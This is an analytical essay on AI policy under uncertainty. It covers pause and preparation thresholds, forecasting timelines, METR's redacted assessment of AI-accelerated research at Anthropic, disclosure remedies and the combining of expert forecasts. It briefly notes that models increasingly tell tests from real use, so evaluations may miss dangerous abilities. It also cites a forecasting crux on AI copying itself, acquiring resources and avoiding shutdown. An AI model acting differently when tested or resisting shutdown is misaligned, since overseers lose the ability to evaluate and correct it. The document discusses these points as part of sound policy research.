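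These promises also depend on how reliable the tests are and whether the companies follow through. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Most commitments are voluntary, there is no standard outside audit, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had kept them unevenly. A company under pressure can raise its threshold just before a model reaches it. Conditional commitments therefore work best when someone other than the company sets the threshold and checks whether a model has reached it.

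### Planning for a wide spread of dates

A conditional commitment does not specify when its trigger will come. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than only the most likely one. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, has an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of 2030.

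Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is convenient. If experts say that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't carry on as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to end. He thinks it probably won't end until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible.

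A spread of dates gives a different probability for each period, so the result of the threshold rule depends on the period chosen. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next. If "fast progress" means arrival within the current term, 28% justifies preparing but falls short of the 40% needed for a pause. Over both terms the chance is 63%, which passes 40% but not 73%. Still, a high chance over six or seven years is not necessarily a reason to pause today. A government might do better to build the means now and decide later whether to pause, if it would notice the danger in time.

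Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He recommends that governments hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he thinks that people who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on early dates. A project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, has about a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field or training students can also be worthwhile for this reason.

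Late arrival would also make plans based on current conditions less useful. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead AI development, and that export controls may have helped China by pushing it to build its own chip industry. Several proposals to slow AI rely on an American lead of a few months. These proposals may suit the next two years, but a government planning for a wide range of dates also needs measures that would work without that lead.

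### Vast losses and disputed costs

Awkwardly, the threshold rule justifies acting on tiny probabilities when losses are enormous, because *C*/(*C* + *L*) approaches zero as *L* grows. If *C*, the cost of preparing, is 1 and *L*, the loss from a catastrophe, is a billion, a probability of one in a billion is enough to justify acting. In Jeffrey's less extreme example, if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, inquiry is rational even with a one in a thousand chance of success. He notes that Pascal's wager, which recommends faith in God because the possible reward is so great, has the same form.

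Arguments of this kind can support opposite actions. Suppose that a pause would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million but raise the chance of a permanent global tyranny by two in a million. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause does more harm than good, but swapping the two guesses reverses that conclusion. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger.

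A government could avoid this by ignoring every probability below some level, but it would then miss serious dangers made up of many small risks. A hundred independent risks of one in a thousand carry a nearly 10% chance that at least one occurs. A better answer is that the case for preparing doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Davidson's estimate of a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036, which leaves out all evidence of recent progress, is more than twice the threshold for preparing, even with *L* at only 50. The objection is much stronger against people who justify drastic measures by multiplying a minute probability by the value of all future generations.

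People also disagree about *C* and *L*, often by far more than a factor of two, and even a factor of two is enough to change whether a pause is justified. If *C* is twice as large and *L* half as large as in the original example, the threshold for pausing rises from 40% to 73%. If *C* is half as large and *L* twice as large, it falls to 14%. Someone who gives fast progress a 30% chance would oppose a pause in the first case and support it in the second. The same changes put the threshold for preparing between about 0.5% and 7%, so this person would prepare in both cases.

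Better forecasts won't settle these disagreements. Bostrom raises *C* by counting people who would die during a delay, and KatjaGrace lowers it by calling the stakes of overregulation minuscule. Counting future generations greatly raises *L*, and whether to count them is a moral question. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that probabilities of catastrophe are guesses that look like measurements, and their complaint applies to these numbers too. The complaint matters less for decisions about preparing, because any probability above a few per cent leads to the same decision.

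The threshold rule therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from the pace of AI progress to how bad each mistake would be, but it doesn't specify who has to prove that. When nobody can, people need a presumption again. Belrose's would allow development to continue, while Yampolskiy's would not.

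## Who can see the evidence of progress

A presumption decides a question only when the evidence can't settle it, and some people have less evidence about AI progress than others. AI companies hold most of it. An Anthropic researcher may use a model for months before customers can buy it, and customers may use it for months before people who follow AI in the news learn what it can do. Two careful people can therefore disagree about the pace of progress because they have seen different evidence, and when one of them demands proof, it may be held by a company that neither of them works for.

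### Who sees what

| Group | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | Unreleased models, training results, failed experiments | Other companies' results, and often the cause of their own speed-up |
| Evaluators working under an agreement | Internal data that the company shares, and staff who can explain it | Whatever the company declines to share |
| Heavy users of paid AI agents | How the best public models handle long tasks | Unreleased models, and how much time the agents really save |
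| Occasional users of free chatbots | Answers to short questions | Gains on long or difficult tasks |
| People who rely on the news | Announcements, accidents, company revenues | Everyday performance |

Progress is especially hard to notice in a free chatbot. Someone who asks it for a recipe gets a good answer now, but would have gotten one years ago too. Hardly any of ChatGPT's free users were using reasoning models until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switches to longer reasoning for some requests. Altman said after the release that 7% of free users were using a reasoning model on a given day. GPT-5 disappointed many heavy users, who already had reasoning models, but it was the first reasoning model many other people had used.

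Revenue figures reach the news easily, but they can mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

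People have changed their minds after getting better access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that before METR's team examined Anthropic, it had not expected AI to be speeding up AI research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the companies closely from outside, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing the internal data, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times. Mowshowitz found the surprise odd because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was very fast. But outsiders had a reason to discount those statements, since the people making them held company shares they could sell.

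Among ordinary users, cause and effect are harder to separate. Programmers who took part in METR's experiments became more reluctant to work without AI as they came to expect more from it. They may have learned what AI can do by using it heavily, or they may have used it heavily because they were already enthusiastic. If the second explanation is common, a difference in beliefs between heavy and light users is weak evidence about who is right.

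### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, the most detailed outside look at one company's pace. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

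According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Without those dates, outsiders would not know where to put a model that the company never released on a chart.

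Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani shortened this to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR compared the new pace with the average over those 19 months. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

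The evidence that outsiders can inspect comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, the past year brought between about 13 months and almost three years of progress at the old rate.

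METR also got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. The public models alone leave that possibility open. Including the unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had recently published, to about 1.9. dprkay, whose redrawn charts combine a jump with a steeper slope, agrees that a jump alone does not fit the data.

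### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled, AI added about 0.8 times the old rate, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old rate, the same share means AI added about a quarter of the old rate. If it tripled, AI added 1.6 times the old rate. We therefore can't tell much about the size of AI's contribution from the 80% figure until the total speed-up is clearer.

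METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI had not taken over the work, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

nostalgebraist offers the main rival interpretation, which is that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's break is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without internal data, and that nobody credited OpenAI's similar break in 2024 to AI agents, because agents were too weak then.

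In this comparison, OpenAI's slope stayed high after 2024 without much help from agents. A lasting change of slope therefore fits either a one-time change in training or a continuing cause such as AI assistance. This weakens one argument for METR's conclusion, because that argument assumes a one-time change in training would produce only a one-time jump.

Timing could help show whether AI assistance caused the speed-up. If it did, faster progress should appear some time after a strong model reaches the company's researchers, because they have to learn to use it and then train something with the results. dprkay points out that a break in late 2025 fits this only if Claude Opus 4.5 was already good enough to start the acceleration, and guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. Hiring could also explain the speed-up. Two of the 11 researchers whom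 METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

The public evidence ends here. METR quotes another researcher's favoured interpretation, but Anthropic redacted everything about it except that it was a factor other than AI. It could be nostalgebraist's explanation or something that no outsider has thought of. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. A reader who prefers METR's account to nostalgebraist's is mostly trusting METR's judgement, which is reasonable because METR saw both the redacted evidence and the possible objections to it.

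### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

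The missing material matters most for bottlenecks, the slow steps that could stop a speed-up from compounding. Mowshowitz concluded from METR's assessment that nobody had observed a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. In an earlier review, METR noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish.

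Redacting the evidence gives readers less reason to trust METR's conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research. They think METR would reach its conclusion with a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, since even good evaluators can misread a company's data. METR's conclusion then raises their estimate from 30% to 56%. If Anthropic had published the evidence, other researchers would probably have caught most misreadings. If that reduced the chance of METR's conclusion being reached in error from 30% to 10%, the same conclusion would raise the estimate to 79%. These probabilities are invented, but the direction holds for anyone who thinks outside checking catches errors.

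METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and it disclosed reasons for caution about that judgement. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

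Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

The dispute reached the British Parliament within a month. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted version. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and said Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off.

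Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He agreed that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that a committee could read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. The danger of helping other developers explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence, but not why the company would not show it to people who promise to keep it secret. Anthropic might expect them to leak it, but White did not say so.

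### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic also told the public less than it told METR about the size of the speed-up. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private numbers, METR found a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

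The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate of 1.97, but even a small underestimate would put the true figure above two. With a standard error of 0.1, the chance of that would be about 38%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough for a reader to call it unlikely. Someone who saw only the public version could just as easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

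A doubling in the pace of progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the July 2026 version defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities overall improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

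That reading is plausible but goes slightly beyond METR's findings. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall. METR's 19-month average also may not be the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained. METR came close to Cotra's position in its companion review of the August risk report, where it judged that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

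In this case, the public heard only the less alarming half of an uncertain estimate. When a company sets the threshold, makes the estimate and writes the announcement, small choices at each step can add up to a large difference in what the public believes.

### People who work with AI can misjudge it

People with direct access to AI can still misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

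Part of the explanation may be that AI's mistakes were easy to miss at first. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent some of the tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A programmer who watches working code appear in seconds may not count the time spent making it good enough to use.

The trial measured the tools of early 2025, though sceptics still cite it as evidence that AI does not help programmers. Later data, which METR (2026) summarised in February, suggest that AI now saves them time. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although neither result was clearly distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because some programmers avoided the study or withheld tasks so as not to risk having to work without AI. AI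 likely helped those people and tasks most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

The original finding about self-knowledge has lasted better than the finding about speed. It is one reason why METR (2026) gave so little weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. People inside the company now offer much larger figures, and these measure different things:

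| What someone measured | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | About 1.6 times | An outsider's estimate |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Company records |
| Anthropic staff's own work, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls of staff |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times | METR's assessment |

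The outsider's estimate comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published before Anthropic announced its Mythos models. Anthropic said the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even honest answers may be misleading, because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped. One researcher told METR they were trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to code. The extra ideas have some value, but they are probably not as good as those that researchers already thought were worth two days of work.

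Cotra shows that people can work twelve times as fast while AI progress only doubles. Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from methods, so researchers must improve them three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then goes up to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

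The match with the polls is weaker evidence than it looks. If the pace of discovery grows with labour raised to the power *a*, improving methods 2.5 times as fast requires 2.5^(1/*a*) times the labour. That is about 6 times with Cotra's *a* of 0.5, under 4 times with 0.7, and 21 times with 0.3. Nobody knows *a* well enough to choose among these values, so nearly any poll result could have seemed to confirm a doubling.

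### The duty to produce what only you can see

Courts have long had to deal with facts that only one side knows. In *R v Turner* (1816), English judges considered the case of a carrier who possessed pheasants and hares, which the law allowed only for people with one of about ten qualifications. The judges held that the carrier had to prove he had one, because he could do so easily and prosecutors could hardly disprove all ten. In the Californian case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required them to explain what had happened.

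The same reasoning applies to AI companies. A legislator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is in roughly the patient's position. If outsiders had to prove that it is while the company kept the evidence, the company could win by staying silent.

But special knowledge cannot settle on its own who bears the burden of proof. A person on trial for murder usually knows better than anyone else whether they did it, but the prosecution must still prove it. Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion from the burden of production, which is the duty to put evidence forward. Companies' special access to facts about their own progress is a good reason to give them the burden of production for those facts. It doesn't follow that they must also persuade everyone that development should continue. Belrose could accept that Anthropic should hand over its data and still insist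 that advocates of a pause use it to make their case.

The same burden applies to a company that argues against a slowdown. If it says that its next model will cure diseases and that a slowdown would lead to deaths, only the company can support the claim about the model, so it should have to produce that evidence.

### Reasons to keep secrets

A company that had to publish its training methods would lose much of its reason to develop them. Courts can examine such secrets without making them public. A judge can read a document in private, or let the other side's experts see it on condition that they do not tell their clients. Byrne's request for a confidential copy is similar. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

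Publishing evidence that AI progress is too fast could make it faster by helping other laboratories, so anyone who worries about the pace should take this objection seriously. Its strength depends on what is published. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work, and an account of which bottlenecks turned out not to matter might help it decide where to spend its effort. But the number of researchers on staff, or the date they began using a new model, gives a rival very little to copy. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic withheld the right information, because they would need to see what it withheld.

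Companies may also gain from looking powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and investors might welcome news that its products were improving twice as fast. Hidden evidence helps such a company because nobody can find mistakes in it. But in August Anthropic publicly understated how close its speed-up might be to twofold, which is hard to explain as hype.

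Courts can assume the worst about evidence that a party withholds. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. This rule is hard to apply to redactions because it is unclear what the worst assumption would be. People who fear rapid progress would assume that the missing pages show faster progress than METR reported, while people who suspect hype would assume slower. If Anthropic would have removed the details in either case, their absence should not change anyone's estimate. METR's statement that the hidden evidence informed its conclusions is a better guide to what the pages contain.

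### Ways of bringing out the evidence

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, treats this imbalance of knowledge as a central problem. It cites tobacco and oil companies whose internal research was more accurate than what they told the public. It adopts the motto "trust but verify" and recommends combining public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. METR's assessment gives a first idea of how some of these remedies would work for evidence about the pace of AI progress.

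| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Every company must publish the same kinds of information | Exceptions for trade secrets |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can contradict their employer | Depends on someone deciding to speak, and on what the law covers |
| Embedded evaluators | Experts see the raw evidence and can question staff | Companies can refuse access or redact the results |
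| Published internal metrics | Anyone can test rival explanations | The company may choose the flattering measures |
| Confidential disclosure to legislators | Elected officials can check a redacted claim | Voters still cannot |

American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks in filings to investors and can be liable for omitting them. Disclosure law had one clear success here when Anthropic wrote in such a filing that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI safety laws have so far required less disclosure on this subject. California's SB 53, adopted a few months after the report, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but allows them to redact trade secrets. They must then describe what they removed, as far as they can, and keep the original for five years. A developer could use that exception for much of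 what Anthropic withheld from METR's readers, though an investigator could still ask for the original later.

Whistleblower protections help most when a company is lying and less when it is being vague, as Anthropic was in August, because a company can choose the more reassuring of two true statements without breaking a rule. The California experts wanted lawmakers to consider protecting people who report in good faith even where no law has been broken. SB 53 is narrower and protects staff who assess risks when they report violations or a serious danger to the public, which might not help a researcher who only thinks the company is understating its pace of progress.

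Embedded evaluators have the best view, and METR learned more in eleven weeks than outsiders had pieced together in a year. But METR was there because Anthropic had invited it. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Three months later, White refused Byrne's request and wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute. Voluntary cooperation is better than nothing, but a company can withdraw it just when an evaluation would reveal the most. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies by law would fix this only if the law also limited redaction. Otherwise, a company could silence an evaluator that had full access, leaving the public in about the same position as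 METR's readers are now.

Published metrics require the least trust. OpenAI released its loss figures in November, and within days gw used them to propose a rival explanation that METR had left out. Nobody could have done this while the figures were secret. Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI, so at least some numbers that companies used to guard are safe to publish. For the dispute with nostalgebraist, it would help to know the scores of unreleased models, when staff began using them, how much the research staff has grown, and how much of each model's training went to reinforcement learning. The last is the most sensitive, but a company could publish it after a year's delay. A company may favour benchmarks on which its models look good or which they have already mastered, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, but evaluators can correct this flaw.

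Legislators could also compel companies to hand over evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee would need technical advisers to interpret the files, and some of its members might leak them. Even so, a subpoena fits the special-access principle closely. Anthropic would have to produce the evidence, competitors would not receive it, and nobody would have decided in advance what it proves. The advisers would then face the problem METR described, which is that people who have seen the same data still disagree about what it means.

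## What disagreement among experts shows

METR's researchers and Anthropic's had seen the same data about the company's progress and were still unsure how to combine them. When two equally well-informed people reach different answers, it is not obvious whether either should change their mind. A legislator who hears one expert put the chance of fast progress at 2% and the other put it at 50% still has to settle on an estimate, and she usually can't check the reasoning behind either figure.

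### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gave the best-known example in 2007. Some friends agree to add a tip to a restaurant bill and split it equally. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have split many bills and been right equally often. Christensen thought the first friend should be much less sure of $43 and consider $45 about as likely.

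Adam Elga defended the same answer, the equal-weight view, in a paper published that year. In his example, two people who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One thinks Horse A won, and the other thinks Horse B did. If the first person trusts her own judgement more simply because it is hers, then after a hundred such disagreements she could conclude, without checking a single result, that she had been right more often and was the better judge. Elga found that absurd and concluded that she should give her friend's view as much weight as her own from the start.

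Thomas Kelly thinks people may sometimes hold firm when a peer disagrees. Suppose the evidence supports giving a claim a probability of 20%, and one peer reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objected that they would have to move to 50% even if the evidence supported 80%, so the evidence itself would no longer make any difference. He thought the peer who had reasoned well could stay closer to 20%, though she should still treat the other's opinion as a sign that she might have made a mistake.

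Kelly is right that opinions don't replace the evidence behind them. But his advice is hard to follow, because someone who misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who read it correctly. It helps the legislator even less, because she has no reading of her own. If she can't tell which expert made the mistake, she has good reason to give them equal weight, even if one of them is right to hold firm.

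### Why forecasters of AI are seldom peers

The friends at the restaurant know they are peers because they have split many bills and checked the results. Nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, because it has never arrived. Forecasters also have different evidence, since an Anthropic researcher sees results that outsiders don't.

Their skills differ too. AI researchers know how the systems work. Superforecasters, who were among the most accurate people in earlier forecasting tournaments, know more about how often surprising predictions come true. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are only about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and that tournament questions have precise wording and clear answers. Few questions about AI catastrophe have either, so neither kind of skill obviously deserves more weight.

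Elga saw a further obstacle in moral and political disputes. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and about many related matters, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these matters, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer.

Someone who expects transformative AI soon usually disagrees with a sceptic about whether current methods will keep working, whether AI can automate research, and how far to trust an argument about something without precedent. These related disagreements give each a reason to discount the other's judgement. Both have the same reason, so it can't help an outsider decide which of them to believe.

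### Four months of argument

If forecasters disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments, bringing them together should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

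The participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers later combined each superforecaster group with an expert group to form larger groups, whose members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

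After four months, the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates had barely converged. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether the participants had simply not engaged enough. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together the two groups looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their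 minds.

One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the participants expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. They largely agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what would happen later in the century and how much to trust long theoretical arguments. The published version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

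The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned participants gave 40%. These outcomes include more than extinction or collapse, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that many of the sceptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it was real.

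### Combining two forecasts

The legislator still needs a number. The plain average of 2% and 50% is 26%. She could instead average the odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which gives

√(1/49 × 1) = 1/7,

or a probability of 12.5%.

The plain average suits a case where one expert understands the matter and the other doesn't, but nobody knows which. The legislator is then equally likely to face a 2% risk or a 50% risk, so the overall risk is 26%. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who think about the question in much the same way but disagree about how strong the evidence is. Evidence multiplies odds, so if one expert overstates its strength by the same factor as the other understates it, the geometric mean cancels their errors.

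The two ways of combining forecasts respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if progress will be fast as if it will not. With the geometric mean of odds, the legislator gets 30% whether she combines the forecasts before or after the experts update on the result. With the plain average, she gets 51% if she combines them before the update and 40% if she combines them after. To remove this inconsistency, she also has to give more weight to the expert who said 50%, because that expert thought the result more likely.

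| Sceptic's forecast | Other expert's forecast | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| One in a million | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

The choice of method for combining experts' estimates hardly matters when the estimates are close together. When they are far apart, a single expert can shift the geometric mean a lot by stating an extreme number. The plain average is almost the same whether a sceptic says 2% or one in a million.

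How a legislator combines the forecasts can change a decision to pause. The plain average is above the lowest threshold worked out earlier for a pause, about 14%, and so supports pausing, but the geometric mean is below it. Neither average reaches the 40% threshold. Both are well above every threshold for preparing, which ran from about 0.5% to 7%, so a legislator who can't decide how to combine the forecasts can still decide to prepare.

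In the 2023 study, the two groups' estimates were 20% and 0.12%. Their plain average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference that comes entirely from the method. The plain average suits a case like this better, because the groups disagreed about how to approach the question as well as about how strong the evidence was.

### Combining many forecasts

The usual way to combine forecasts from a large group is to take the median, the forecast in the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation. But the median can hide a worried minority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but the mean was 16.2%,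 pulled up by a minority who gave high figures. If that minority knew something the others didn't, the median would not reflect it.

Asking more experts helps less than one might expect, because experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of *n* forecasts is then about as reliable as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about five. A survey of thousands can therefore be precise about what researchers believe and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

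Estimating a date from survey answers takes more analysis than reporting a single probability. The 2023 survey asked researchers for pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The single year that newspapers report therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices.

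### The continuing panel

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for forecasts every month. Its members include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of their best guesses is therefore too narrow. If the two sources contribute equally, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide. The experts also expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies predicted.

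The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Members rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which electricity, a "technology of the century", scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

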